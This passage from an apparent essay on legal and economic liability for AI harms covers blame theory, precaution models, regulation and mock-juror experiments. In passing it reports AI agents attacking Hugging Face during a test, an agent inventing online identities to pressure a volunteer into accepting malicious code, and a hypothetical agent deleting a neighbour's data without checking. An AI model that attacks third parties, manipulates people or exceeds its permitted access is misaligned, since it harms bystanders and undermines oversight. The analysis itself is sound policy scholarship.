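The operators in these cases did make mistakes, but Elish objects that the public saw only the operators' mistakes. She also offers a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, perhaps because the technicians could not have seen the fault and investigators had already spent months on it before the story became public. A few well-known accidents can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly, but they suggest that unfair blame is most likely just after a dramatic failure with someone at the controls.

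An AI company could shift blame for its agent's actions onto a person hired to approve them. A reviewer approving 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. If the public blames the reviewer for missing a bad one, the company has less reason to improve the agent. The reviewer deserves serious blame only if he had the time, information and authority to stop the action. Users can be unfairly blamed too. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* objects to blaming "supposedly irresponsible users" of the companion app Replika when the app lacked an effective age check.

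### Blame for the last harm and duties to prevent the next

Philosophers distinguish backward-looking responsibility, which concerns who deserves blame for a past harm, from forward-looking responsibility, which concerns who should prevent the next one. If a bear escapes from a zoo and mauls a visitor, the bear caused the injury, but the zoo had a duty to keep the cage locked. The zoo still has that duty after the attack, even if an investigation finds that an earthquake broke the lock.

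One can call the agents the source of the attack on Hugging Face and still hold that OpenAI had a duty to contain them. It had that duty because it could retrain and contain them, regardless of what it had wanted or ordered.

Søgaard and Stamatiou consider a purely forward-looking test, under which a party is responsible for a harm if restraining that party is the most effective way to prevent it. They think this would usually mean withdrawing the product, and restraining the developer only if it seemed likely to release other harmful products. They doubt that anyone can yet identify such developers in advance. That is too pessimistic, since developers differ in how they test their models and in how many of their earlier models have caused trouble.

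A worse problem is that the test ignores fairness. The most effective way to prevent injuries like the one in the running example might be to ban people with depression from using chatbots, but that would make the victims responsible for avoiding a fault in someone else's product. So a forward-looking duty has to depend partly on who created the danger, as well as on who could stop it.

### Does "misaligned" excuse or accuse?

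Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, argues that phrases like "going rogue" benefit AI companies, because people who think agents act on their own will pay less attention to the humans who built them. He quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", in which designers, deployers, customers and users can all say that nobody knows yet who is responsible. The public may be harder to distract than he fears. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that participants in its experiments still held developers causally responsible when an AI played a leading part.

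"Misaligned" is a less convenient word for a developer than "rogue". It implies that the model's behaviour departed from what the developer intended, which clears the developer of malice. But it also implies that the training failed, and the developer was in charge of the training. Forrester's *Gone Rogue?* goes further and calls misalignment "a predictable result of flawed training incentives and ambiguous instructions". If that is true of a particular failure, the developer was probably careless. If no known method would have prevented the failure, the developer may have trained the model as well as anyone could, and the criticism applies instead to its decision to release or test the model where the failure could hurt someone.

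Other descriptions suggest that different people are responsible. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* traces the erratic behaviour of hacking agents to how they are built. A program repeatedly prompts a model trained on many computer hacks for the next step, then carries it out. That implicates whoever assembled the system, who may be a deployer. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Ahmed quotes, said Anthropic's agents were doing exactly what people had told them to do. His description does not fit another incident in Ahmed's article, in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was running the test, said such behaviour had appeared "without specific prompting".

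How a company describes a harmful output affects how it fixes the problem, as well as who gets blamed. If the model did what it was told, better instructions will help, but if it departed from its instructions, it needs different training or tighter containment. A company that chooses the description its lawyers prefer may therefore fix the wrong thing.

### Is liability without fault unfair?

Matthias and Sparrow both think it unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control. This is a strong objection to punishing a careful engineer or calling her negligent. It is a weaker objection to making her company pay, because paying for a loss need not imply guilt. If the company does not pay, the loss will usually fall on the victim, who had even less control over the model.

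Søgaard and Stamatiou describe an argument from benefit, which holds that a developer that profits from its model's unpredictable successes should also answer for its unpredictable failures. One reply is that users and the public benefit too. Matthias gives the example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Society accepts the machine's known errors because the machine does more good than harm, which suggests that society should share the cost of those errors. A developer can spread this cost through its prices. If a service with 10 million subscribers causes 20 injuries a year that reasonable care would not have prevented, and compensation is $1 million per injury, full compensation costs each subscriber $2 a year. The argument works less well for a university that gives its model away, because it has no subscribers to charge.

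Another argument bases liability on risk rather than profit. The legal scholar George Fletcher proposed in 1972 that people should pay for harm they cause by exposing others to much greater risk than they face in return. Drivers endanger one another about equally, so a driver should pay only if he was at fault. By contrast, the Munich publisher posed no comparable danger to Google, and Hugging Face posed none to OpenAI. On this view, liability without fault is fairest when the victim is a stranger, and harder to justify when the victim is an adult user who understood the risk and chose the product for its benefits. The distressed user in the running example hardly fits that description.

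Liability can still be unfair because of luck. If two developers take equal care and only one causes a disaster, they deserve the same moral judgement, but only one has to pay for the damage. Insurance can reduce this unfairness by replacing an unpredictable loss with a regular premium, as long as insurers will cover the risk and the developer can afford the premium.

Responsibility could also be assigned by consent. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. An AI company could ask its chief executive to do the same before each release. Someone who volunteers and is paid accordingly would have little reason to complain later that the arrangement was unfair. She would also have a personal reason to read the test results before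 signing, though the company could undermine that incentive by giving the role to someone who has no power to delay the release.

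## What economic models predict about precaution

Economists usually ask how a company will act under each liability rule, rather than who deserves blame. In their standard model, the company calculates the expected cost of every option and picks the lowest. Real companies are less consistent, but economists can use the model to estimate how much a change in liability should affect a company's behavior, and when it should have no effect.

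### The basic calculation

Suppose a developer spends x on precaution before it releases a model. The model then causes a harm H with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. If the developer bears a share s of the loss, it chooses x to minimise

x + s · p(x) · H

Other people bear any loss the developer doesn't pay for, so the best level of precaution for society minimises x + p(x) · H, where x is spending on precaution, p(x) is the probability of harm at that spending, and H is the size of the loss. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, shows that the developer would choose this same level if it paid for all the harm it caused.

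Suppose the harm H is $100 million and its probability is p(x) = 0.10 · e^(−x), where x is the developer's spending on precaution in millions of dollars. With no precaution the chance of harm is 10 percent, and each extra million removes about 63 percent of the remaining chance. If the developer expects to pay for a fraction s of the harm, another dollar of precaution is worth spending as long as it cuts the developer's expected damages by more than a dollar. The saving falls to exactly one dollar when 10 · s · e^(−x) = 1, so the developer spends ln(10s) million dollars. If s is 0.1 or less, the developer spends nothing, because even the first dollar would not pay for itself.

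| Developer's share of the loss | How it could come about | Spending on precaution | Chance of harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer is fully liable | $2.30m | 1% | $3.30m |
| 0.5 | A court divides the loss equally with the user | $1.61m | 2% | $3.61m |
| 0.2 | The developer is fully liable but can pay only $20m | $0.69m | 5% | $5.69m |
| 0.1 or less | The blame falls on an AI system that owns nothing | $0 | 10% | $10.00m |

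Halving the developer's share of liability doubles the chance of harm until the developer spends nothing on precaution. The first halving raises total costs only slightly, because the developer's savings on precaution offset most of the cost of the extra accidents. Later cuts raise total costs much more. A court that assigns half the fault to a user therefore weakens the developer's incentive to take precautions only moderately, while one that assigns the developer a tenth of the fault removes it.

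The figures are invented, and the result depends on the smooth curve. In the earlier example about distressed users, the $1 million safeguard was all or nothing, so changing the developer's share made no difference unless it crossed the 25 percent threshold. Alignment work probably includes both all-or-nothing spending and spending that can be increased gradually.

The bottom row also assumes that damages are the only loss the developer could face. If an accident would cost it $20 million in lost customers regardless of the court's decision, it would still spend $0.69 million on precaution. Blaming the AI system removes the whole incentive only if customers, staff and investors also accept the excuse.

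### Precautions that courts cannot see

In the table, the developer pays its share of the loss however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays nothing if it took the care the court requires. Suppose the court requires $2.30 million of precaution and can measure it accurately. A developer that would otherwise bear the full loss can spend that sum and owe nothing, or spend less and face a total expected cost of at least $3.30 million, so it takes the required care.

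Negligence also makes the division of fault less important. If a careless developer had to pay only half the loss, its best careless option would still cost $2.61 million, so it would still prefer to spend $2.30 million. Its behaviour changes only when its share falls below about 37 percent. Shavell finds that under comparative fault the exact percentages do not matter, as long as courts set the right standards, because each party expects the other to be careful and so expects to be the only one at fault if it is careless itself. That reasoning fails for the distressed user in the running example, because a developer can predict that many such users will not be careful.

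The bigger weakness is that a court can require only the precautions it can observe. In Shavell's example, a court can often establish how fast a driver was going but would struggle to establish whether the driver looked in the mirror often enough. Likewise, a court can check whether a developer ran a standard safety test, but it can hardly tell how hard the staff tried to explain a strange result or how carefully they chose the training examples.

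Suppose the court can see only the first $1.61 million of useful precaution. Under negligence, the developer spends that much and stops, leaving a 2 percent chance of harm for which it would owe nothing. Under strict liability, it spends another $0.69 million, even though the court can't see the extra precaution, because doing so cuts its expected damages from $2 million to $1 million.

Some risk remains even when everyone takes the care that courts can require. Dari Mattiacci argues in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level* that this risk should fall on the party whose actions affect the expected loss more and whose precautions are harder for a court to verify. That party is almost certainly the developer when harm comes from how a model responds to a distressed user, but not when it comes from the access a shopkeeper gives a rented agent.

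*Precaution v. avoidance* finds that negligence works better than strict liability when injurers can spend money on escaping liability as well as on taking care. A careful company has little liability to escape under negligence, but a strictly liable company always gains by hiding where a harm came from. This matters for AI because the developer usually holds the logs needed to establish what its model did.

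### How much a company releases

Liability also affects how often a company does something dangerous. Shavell calls this the activity level, which he first distinguished from care in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*. A dog owner takes care by using a leash, and reduces the activity by taking fewer walks. For a developer, the activity level is roughly how many products it releases and how widely people use them.

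Suppose a developer could put its model into four products. Each needs $2.30 million of precaution and would still cause $1 million of expected harm. Before these costs, the products would earn $10 million, $5 million, $3 million and $2 million. Under strict liability, the developer releases the first two, because each earns more than $3.30 million. Under negligence, it also releases the third, which earns the developer a $0.70 million profit and causes $1 million of expected harm to other people. With no liability, it releases all four and takes no precautions.

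Under a negligence rule, companies can be careful but still release too much. Negligence and strict liability differ little in their effect on a product that is safe when made carefully, such as a spelling checker, but they differ a lot for one that remains dangerous despite every reasonable precaution. This is why Shavell thinks strict liability suits activities such as blasting.

A court could close the gap by treating the release itself as negligent. Shavell cites an influential summary of American law under which driving down an icy mountain road may be negligent, even if the driver is careful, unless the trip is very useful. Florida makes a related argument in its complaint about the release of GPT-4o. But judges would have to weigh a product's benefits to millions of people against its risks, and Shavell thinks courts usually lack the information to judge how much of an activity is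 worthwhile.

### Why users need a reason to be careful

Some accidents cost the least overall when both the injurer and the victim take care. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident costs 100. Its probability is 15 percent if nobody is careful, 12 percent if only the victim is, 10 percent if only the injurer is, and 6 percent if both are. Care costs the injurer 3 and the victim 2. The sum of care costs and expected accident losses is lowest, at 11, when both take care. If victims can always recover everything they lose, they have no reason to spend the 2, so only the injurer takes care and the total rises to 13. Reducing or denying damages for careless victims gives them a reason to take care.

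This is the best economic argument for taking users' conduct into account, but it applies poorly to suicide and serious injury. Shavell notes that victims already have a strong reason to avoid harms that money cannot compensate for. Someone who ignores a danger to their own life is unlikely to respond to a 30 percent cut in damages, but the developer may well. The argument works better for a business that loses money because it let an agent make payments without checking them.

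Gabison and Xian discuss a simpler test, which places liability on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. They suggest this favours holding the AI provider liable, since users, like the shopkeeper, may be unable to find or correct a defect. Shavell warns that the test can mislead where both sides should take precautions. The test fits a flaw in the model's training better than a bad decision about what the agent is allowed to do.

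No liability rule can give both the developer and the victim the right incentive to limit their activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss and a court can't make both do so. A fine can give both the full incentive if the developer pays the state an amount equal to the harm and the victim bears their own loss, but the victim then receives no compensation. California's claim for civil penalties against OpenAI partly resembles this arrangement, but nothing ties the penalties to the size of the harm.

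### Developers that cannot pay

A company that can pay only $20 million treats a judgment of $100 million as one of $20 million. In Shavell's model (*The Judgment Proof Problem*, 1986), a company with very few assets takes no care, and one with more assets takes more care as they grow. A company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause also engages in too much risky activity, because it ignores the part it couldn't pay for. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

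The problem is less severe under negligence, because taking due care frees a company from liability. In the example, a developer able to pay $40 million would spend $1.39 million under strict liability but the full $2.30 million under negligence. In Shavell's model, care takes only effort, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money, as an AI company's precautions do.

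Companies that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have little reason to buy insurance. If the developer with $20 million bought cover for the whole $100 million, four-fifths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on victims. A law could require it to buy this cover. As with the insured agents discussed earlier, this restores the developer's full incentive to take precautions if the insurer can tell good precautions from bad. If the insurer can't, the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, so the developer spends nothing on precautions, whereas without insurance it would have spent $0.69 million to protect its own assets.

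*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care only where insurers can observe that care. A later section discusses whether AI insurers can do this in practice.

The other remedies have drawbacks too. A rule that developers must hold $100 million in assets would exclude a start-up that could easily afford the $1 million of expected harm it causes. Holding a parent company or another business partner liable works if that party has money and can control the risk. Safety regulation requires precautions directly, but a company that complies still doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may release too many models.

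A company may also escape liability because nobody sues it, for example because a victim cannot trace a fake image to the model that made it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this from inability to pay. Larger damages can correct the first problem but not the second. A company with a one-in-five chance of having to pay $100 million has the same incentive to take care as one that is certain to be held liable but has only $20 million. If courts multiplied the award by five, the first company would take full care, but the second would not change its behavior because it still could not lose more than $20 million.

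### Punitive damages for near misses

The largest AI companies could easily pay $100 million, so for them the judgment-proof problem concerns catastrophes. In Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would exceed any plausible insurance policy and bankrupt the company, which would therefore have no financial reason to care whether one million people died or ten million.

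In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages when a company causes a smaller harm that it can pay for, if the same conduct also created a risk of catastrophe. The company would then pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers and deployers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

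For example, suppose a weakness in containment creates a one-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million, but a developer worth $5 billion can lose no more than $5 billion, so it counts the risk as only $50,000. Suppose the same weakness also creates a 1 percent chance of a minor break-in. If a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages for the break-in, the developer's expected payment rises by $10 million, roughly the amount missing from its calculation. The attack on Hugging Face would be an obvious candidate for such damages.

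A developer might respond to punitive damages by preventing minor accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. It could train its agents to avoid only the kinds of break-in that people notice, for example. Weil acknowledges this danger and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent more of the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the larger risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he adds that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the smaller harm and the larger risk are correlated. This is the right condition, but applying it would require experts to testify about a correlation that nobody has measured.

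Experts would also disagree about the chance of catastrophe. If one expert puts it at one in 10,000 and another at one in a million, the award in the example could be $10 billion or $100 million. A developer facing that range would have strong reasons both to be careful and to conceal small accidents. The proposal therefore needs a duty to report such accidents, with serious penalties for hiding one.

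In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability deals badly with catastrophic risks that are unlikely to produce a smaller accident first. He also accepts that it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to make a leading lab pay for the harm that follows when its progress pushes competitors to hurry.

American law is another obstacle. Weil's *Post series on “Liability Law for reducing Existential Risk from AI”* identifies two shortcomings, the need to prove negligence and tight limits on punitive damages. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's actual loss. If the minor break-in did $10 million of harm, the award in the example would be a hundred times that. A statute might help but could not override a constitutional limit.

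Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that tort law should lead, disagreeing with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who expect it mainly to fill gaps until there is proper regulation. By February 2026, his framework also included strict liability and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an event notice from Harvard College (2026). The insurance would increase how much a company could pay. However, regulators can inspect a model before release, an advantage that no damages formula can provide when a danger may give no warning.

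### When contracts undo the law's choice

Whether a court holds the developer or the deployer liable may not matter if the two can bargain. Gabison and Xian apply the Coase theorem to AI companies and their customers. If bargaining costs little and the legal position is clear, the parties will agree on whatever arrangement leaves them best off together, and the law affects only who pays whom.

In the example, the model is equally safe whether the law makes the deployer or the developer pay for the whole $100 million harm. If the deployer is liable, precaution by the developer would cut the deployer's expected damages from $10 million to $1 million, so the deployer would willingly pay the developer more than the $2.30 million the precaution costs. If the developer is liable, it takes the precaution anyway and charges a higher fee.

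Several things can prevent this result. A deployer that pays for a precaution may be unable to check whether the developer took it. The deployer could instead ask the developer to cover any damages, but the developer may refuse because it can't foresee how the deployer will use the model. Bargaining also becomes harder in a long supply chain, where the companies at either end may never have dealt with each other.

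The result also fails if the liable company cannot pay for the full harm. If victims can sue only a deployer with $5 million, the deployer and developer together can lose at most $5 million. Even with a perfect contract, they will spend nothing on precaution, because they bear only 5% of the harm between them. Making the developer liable as well would change their behaviour if the developer is well funded.

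The main exception is harm to people outside the contract. If the law blames an attack on an AI system that owns nothing, the developer and deployer owe nothing, and the best contract for them includes no precaution. Potential victims would together gain $9 million from a precaution that costs $2.30 million, but they can't offer to pay for it because they don't know they are potential victims. Hugging Face, for example, had no reason to negotiate with OpenAI over a test it had never heard of.

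In theory, customers are better protected than strangers. Shavell points out that people pay less for a product they believe is dangerous, so a company has a reason to make it safer even without liability. This incentive depends on customers knowing roughly how risky the product is. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child cannot easily find out how often it gives dangerous advice.

In Shavell's competitive market, liability encourages precaution even though companies raise their prices to cover expected damages along with their other costs. A developer that takes full precaution has to recover $3.30 million from its customers, while a careless rival has to recover $10 million, so the careful developer can charge less and win the business. The incentive disappears only if every company pays the same amount regardless of its safety record, as with a flat tax on AI companies.

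### Who invests in an AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) builds these ideas into a model of one developer that sells access to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each deployer over the fee. Each deployer then decides how much safety training to add, and finally the deployers compete for customers.

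In the main version of the economic model, only the deployers pay for accidents. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer AI model saves the deployers money and the developer can charge them for part of the saving. But it gets only part, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The deployers generally invest more than would be best for the industry, since each is trying to gain an advantage over the others.

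Suppose the deployers pay by subscription, each side has equal bargaining power, and the effectiveness of the developer's data for the deployers grows with the square root of its amount. If the deployers also do some safety training themselves, the formulas imply that the developer invests about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The final products are no less safe, because each deployer makes up the difference, but the industry wastes money because every deployer pays separately for work the developer could have done once for all of them. If the deployers do no safety training, the developer's underinvestment makes the products less safe.

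An appendix covers the case where the developer is liable too. The companies can avoid part of the cost of accidents through more safety training, but the rest is unavoidable. Safety investment rises and falls with the margin left after unavoidable costs, including the unavoidable part of liability, multiplied by the avoidable cost of accidents. The figures in the table are invented and scaled so that the most a customer would pay is 1.

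| Change in the law | Margin | Avoidable accident cost | Product | Effect on safety investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.050 | 0.0300 | – |
| New developer liability, all for avoidable accidents | 0.60 | 0.070 | 0.0420 | Rises |
| New developer liability, mostly for unavoidable accidents | 0.50 | 0.055 | 0.0275 | Falls |
| Existing liability split between developer and deployers | 0.60 | 0.050 | 0.0300 | None, but fees rise |

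New liability raises investment if training can prevent most of the accidents that the liability covers. It lowers investment if most of them would happen anyway, because the business becomes less profitable and there is less to gain by improving it. If the law only moves existing liability from deployers to the developer, the developer recovers the cost through its fees and nothing else changes. This last result is another instance of the Coase theorem, and it depends on Tsoy's assumption, in this version of the model, that the developer and each deployer can bargain over the deployer's safety work as well as the fee.

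A fall in investment is not necessarily bad for victims. In the third case, the deployers would also produce about a sixth less and so use the model less. Shavell would count that as a benefit if the accidents are unavoidable and the lost uses are worth less than the harm. But if the goal is to make each model safer, the condition favours liability for failures that developers know how to reduce, such as the short-story trick. An accurate negligence rule limits liability in this way, because developers pay nothing for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented.

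Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk. It covers smaller errors that become predictably rarer as developers add training data, and it assumes that deployers are all alike and that AI drives none of them out of business. Its finding that shifting liability only changes fees therefore doesn't apply to an attack that could bankrupt the developer. Nor does it apply to a change that moves costs from the victim to the industry, because that would create new liability rather than shift existing liability.

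### Weak rules that backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that weak safety regulation can backfire. In its model, a developer sets an AI system's initial level of safety, and a deployer can then raise it. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both.

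In one example from Laufer and colleagues, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50 without regulation. If the regulator requires the deployer to reach 0.49, safety falls to 0.49. With an equal split of the revenue, the developer's contribution drops from 0.25 to zero, because it knows the deployer must meet the standard regardless and leaves all the work to the deployer. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, while the deployer's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that in the simple version of their model, some weak standard for deployers will backfire under any revenue split that gives both companies a share.

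Strong standards for both companies have the opposite effect. If the regulator requires 0.50 from the developer and 1.00 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both companies would have liked to promise each other this much effort, but each would have been tempted to do less once the other had committed. Regulation makes the promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for it.

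A deployer that meets a minimum standard owes nothing more, but under strict liability it would still pay for accidents. Negligence is closer to the model's minimum standard, so if courts held only deployers to a modest duty of care, developers might rely on deployers in the same way.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for either the developer or the deployers never backfires by reducing total investment, although a very strict one might drive companies away. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and less direct treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the negotiation probably matters too. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the companies agree on their shares before the developer invests, so a developer that neglects safety keeps its share. In Tsoy's, they agree on the fee afterwards, so a developer that neglected safety has to accept a lower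 one. Deployers that rent access to a finished model are closer to Tsoy's case. Backfiring is more of a danger in long partnerships with a fixed share of revenue, such as the one Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to years before OpenAI trained its current models.

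## Experiments on whom people blame

The economic models take the developer's share of the loss as given. In American trials, jurors often decide that share, so it matters whom ordinary people blame when an AI system causes harm. Researchers usually study this by giving people a short story about an accident and asking who was at fault. None of the experiments below involved a company setting a safety budget. Their results can suggest what share of the blame a developer should expect, but predicting how that share affects precautions requires an economic model.

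### Mock jurors and a party that cannot pay

Nguyen and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments, published in November 2026. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and registered their predictions before collecting the data. Participants learned a simplified legal test of fault, based on carelessness, causation and foreseeability. Each then judged two of four cases in which someone lost $100,000:

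- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system, and shared recordings of her begging for help. A scammer played one to her husband, who paid the ransom without calling her.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition followed an AI system's diet, which a friend had passed on with advice of his own to fast once a week. He ignored the system's warning to see a doctor, and the fasting put him in hospital.
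- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot to get feedback. The company trained its model on the file, the model later reproduced long excerpts for strangers, and the author lost his book deal.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website. It freed up space by deleting the records of a neighbour whose shop shared the server.

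In every case, a single company had both developed and deployed the AI system, so the study does not show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it among the other three. In the last round, participants learned the rules for converting fault into payments and divided the fault again, while an on-screen calculator showed what each party would pay.

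In the first round, 36 percent of participants gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. They did so in about 40 percent of judgments on the manuscript case and 37 percent on the deleted records, but in 16 percent on the kidnapping and 10 percent on the diet, where the researchers had left the company out of the chain of causes. One participant gave the system 65 percent of the fault for the deleted records because it had not checked with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it a smaller share in the manuscript case, reasoning that the deployer should have taught it not to repeat confidential text.

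Some of this blame moved to the victim or the user once the AI system could no longer take it. Nguyen and colleagues put the frequency at anywhere from 27 to 73 percent of the judgments that had blamed the system. The range is so wide because they used two benchmarks for how much the deployer should have taken on. If the system is like an employee, the company should inherit its entire share, and any noticeable part that lands on the victim or user is misplaced. That happened in 71 of 97 judgments. If the remaining parties should instead split the system's share in proportion to the fault they already had, as American courts often do when one defendant is bankrupt, only an increase beyond that proportion counts. That happened in 26 of 95 judgments. (The other two had blamed the AI system for everything, which left no proportions to preserve.)

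Three participants who judged the manuscript case all initially assigned 10 percent of the blame to the author, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the editor and 15 percent to the AI system. The table shows their second answers and what the author would recover if each defendant paid only its own share.

| What the participant did with the AI's 15 percent | Author's fault | Company's fault | Editor's fault | Author recovers | Company owes |
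|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Spread it in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Moved fault to the author and editor | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Under the last division, the company pays $25,000 less than under the first. The editor pays $10,000 of that, and the author loses the other $15,000. If the editor has no money, the author collects $30,000, compared with $55,000 under the first division.

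A change of that size would affect how much a developer spends on precaution. In the earlier model of a $100 million harm, a developer that expected to bear 55 percent of the loss would spend about $1.70 million, leaving a 1.8 percent chance of harm. If it expected to bear 30 percent, it would spend $1.10 million, and the chance would rise to 3.3 percent.

But this is one participant's answer, and a developer plans for the average verdict. Blame moved in only 18 percent of all judgments on the broad measure and 7 percent on the narrow one. The participant in the bottom row also gave the company less fault than when the AI system was on the list, which looks more like a change of mind about the case than a transfer of blame from the AI system. The study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI system still on the list, so nobody can tell how much of the movement came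 from participants simply reconsidering their answers.

The participants also differed from a real jury in that they all had at least a bachelor's degree and decided alone after reading one paragraph. At a trial, a competent lawyer for the author would make the argument that one participant wrote unprompted: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

### When jurors know what a verdict will cost

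Under some American rules, a small change in the fault assigned to a victim can greatly change the damages, as when victims who are at least 50 percent at fault recover nothing. Jurors who know this might adjust their findings to get the result they want. If they do, a legislature that changed the rule would change what companies pay by less than it expected.

Nguyen and colleagues found little of this. They tested four such rules and compared each with rules without sudden jumps. The share of judgments favourable to the victim rose by 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points, but none of the four increases was statistically distinguishable from zero. Pooling all four gave a rise of 3.9 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed one of the thresholds, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group.

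None of the people who explained why they crossed a threshold mentioned the money. One cut the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent and called it "a small adjustment". Another raised the company's share from 10 to 51 percent, the threshold at which it could owe the full award, after assuming that the company had given the editor reason to think the manuscript was safe. The case description contained no such assurance.

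The study is a weak test of the rule that bars any victim who is even slightly at fault, because fewer than a quarter of the relevant judgments started with the victim barred but close enough to the threshold. It is a better test of joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole award from one defendant. In the kidnapping and diet cases, 88 percent of the relevant judgments had given the company no fault, so a juror who wanted a rich defendant to pay needed only to find the company 1 percent at fault, but very few did so.

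On this basis, Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and unintentionally cause one indivisible harm. Nevada and Oregon generally make each careless defendant pay only its own share, but the proposal is modeled on their exceptions for hazardous waste. In the bottom row of the table, the author could then collect the full $75,000 from the company even if the editor was bankrupt. The company would have more reason to take care than if it had only taken on the AI's share, because it might owe $75,000 instead of $55,000.

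The proposal would not return the $15,000 the author lost when the participant shifted fault to him. It would not help in the 23 of 97 judgments where blame moved to the victim alone. Under the proposal, a small company with a minor share of the fault could also have to pay the whole award. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this might slow smaller developers, but think stronger incentives to align and insure AI systems are worth it. That view depends on how companies respond, which their experiment did not test.

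### Whether blaming the AI spares the company

Older studies did not ask participants to divide a fixed amount of blame. Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, used stories based on publicised AI failures. When a story included a moral violation, people thought the AI had acted more wrongly, but they did not think worse of the organisation, the programmer or the users. Participants may have blamed the AI instead of its makers, but only 43.5 percent of those who read about a violation were sure that one had occurred, and people who doubt that anything wrong happened have little reason to blame a company.

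Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, reached a different result in three studies with 1,153 participants. An AI system either rejected a job applicant or sent an emergency patient to the back of the queue, and in some versions the patient died. Participants heavily blamed both the developer and the organisation using the system. Blaming the AI did not reduce blame for the developer. People who justified their answers by stressing the machine's role blamed the developer about a third of a point more on a seven-point scale.

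In these studies, blame for the developer rose most clearly when the system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, such as the applicant's sex, while blame for the hospital rose most when the patient died. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame the developer for how the system reasons and the hospital for where it is used, because that is what each seems to control. If customers think the same way, a visibly unfair model would hurt a developer's reputation more than a fair model that a hospital uses badly. Adding a non-discriminatory explanation did not change how much people blamed anyone, so a developer could not expect to gain or lose much by making its system explain its decisions.

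Nguyen and colleagues describe another 2023 study by Lima's team, in which people held developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. That expectation is good for victims, since developers are usually richer, but the study measured what people think is fair, not what a jury would award under a judge's instructions.

The conflicting results come partly from how researchers ask the question. Lima's participants rated each party separately and could give everyone the maximum. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide 100 percent of the responsibility for failures such as a photo app labelling Black people as gorillas. Because the total was fixed, blaming the AI more meant blaming someone else less. On average, participants gave the AI less than 8 percent, the programmer 40 percent, the company 35 percent and the government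 17 percent.

Both formats resemble real situations. A jury that divides fault works with a fixed total, so blaming the machine can save the company money if jurors do not pass the machine's share back to the company. Public opinion has no fixed total, and customers can despise a chatbot and its maker equally. A developer may therefore gain more in court than in reputation from persuading people that its AI acted alone. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper about the public's desire to punish AI, lists whether blaming AI lets its developers avoid blame as an open question.

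### Humanlike descriptions

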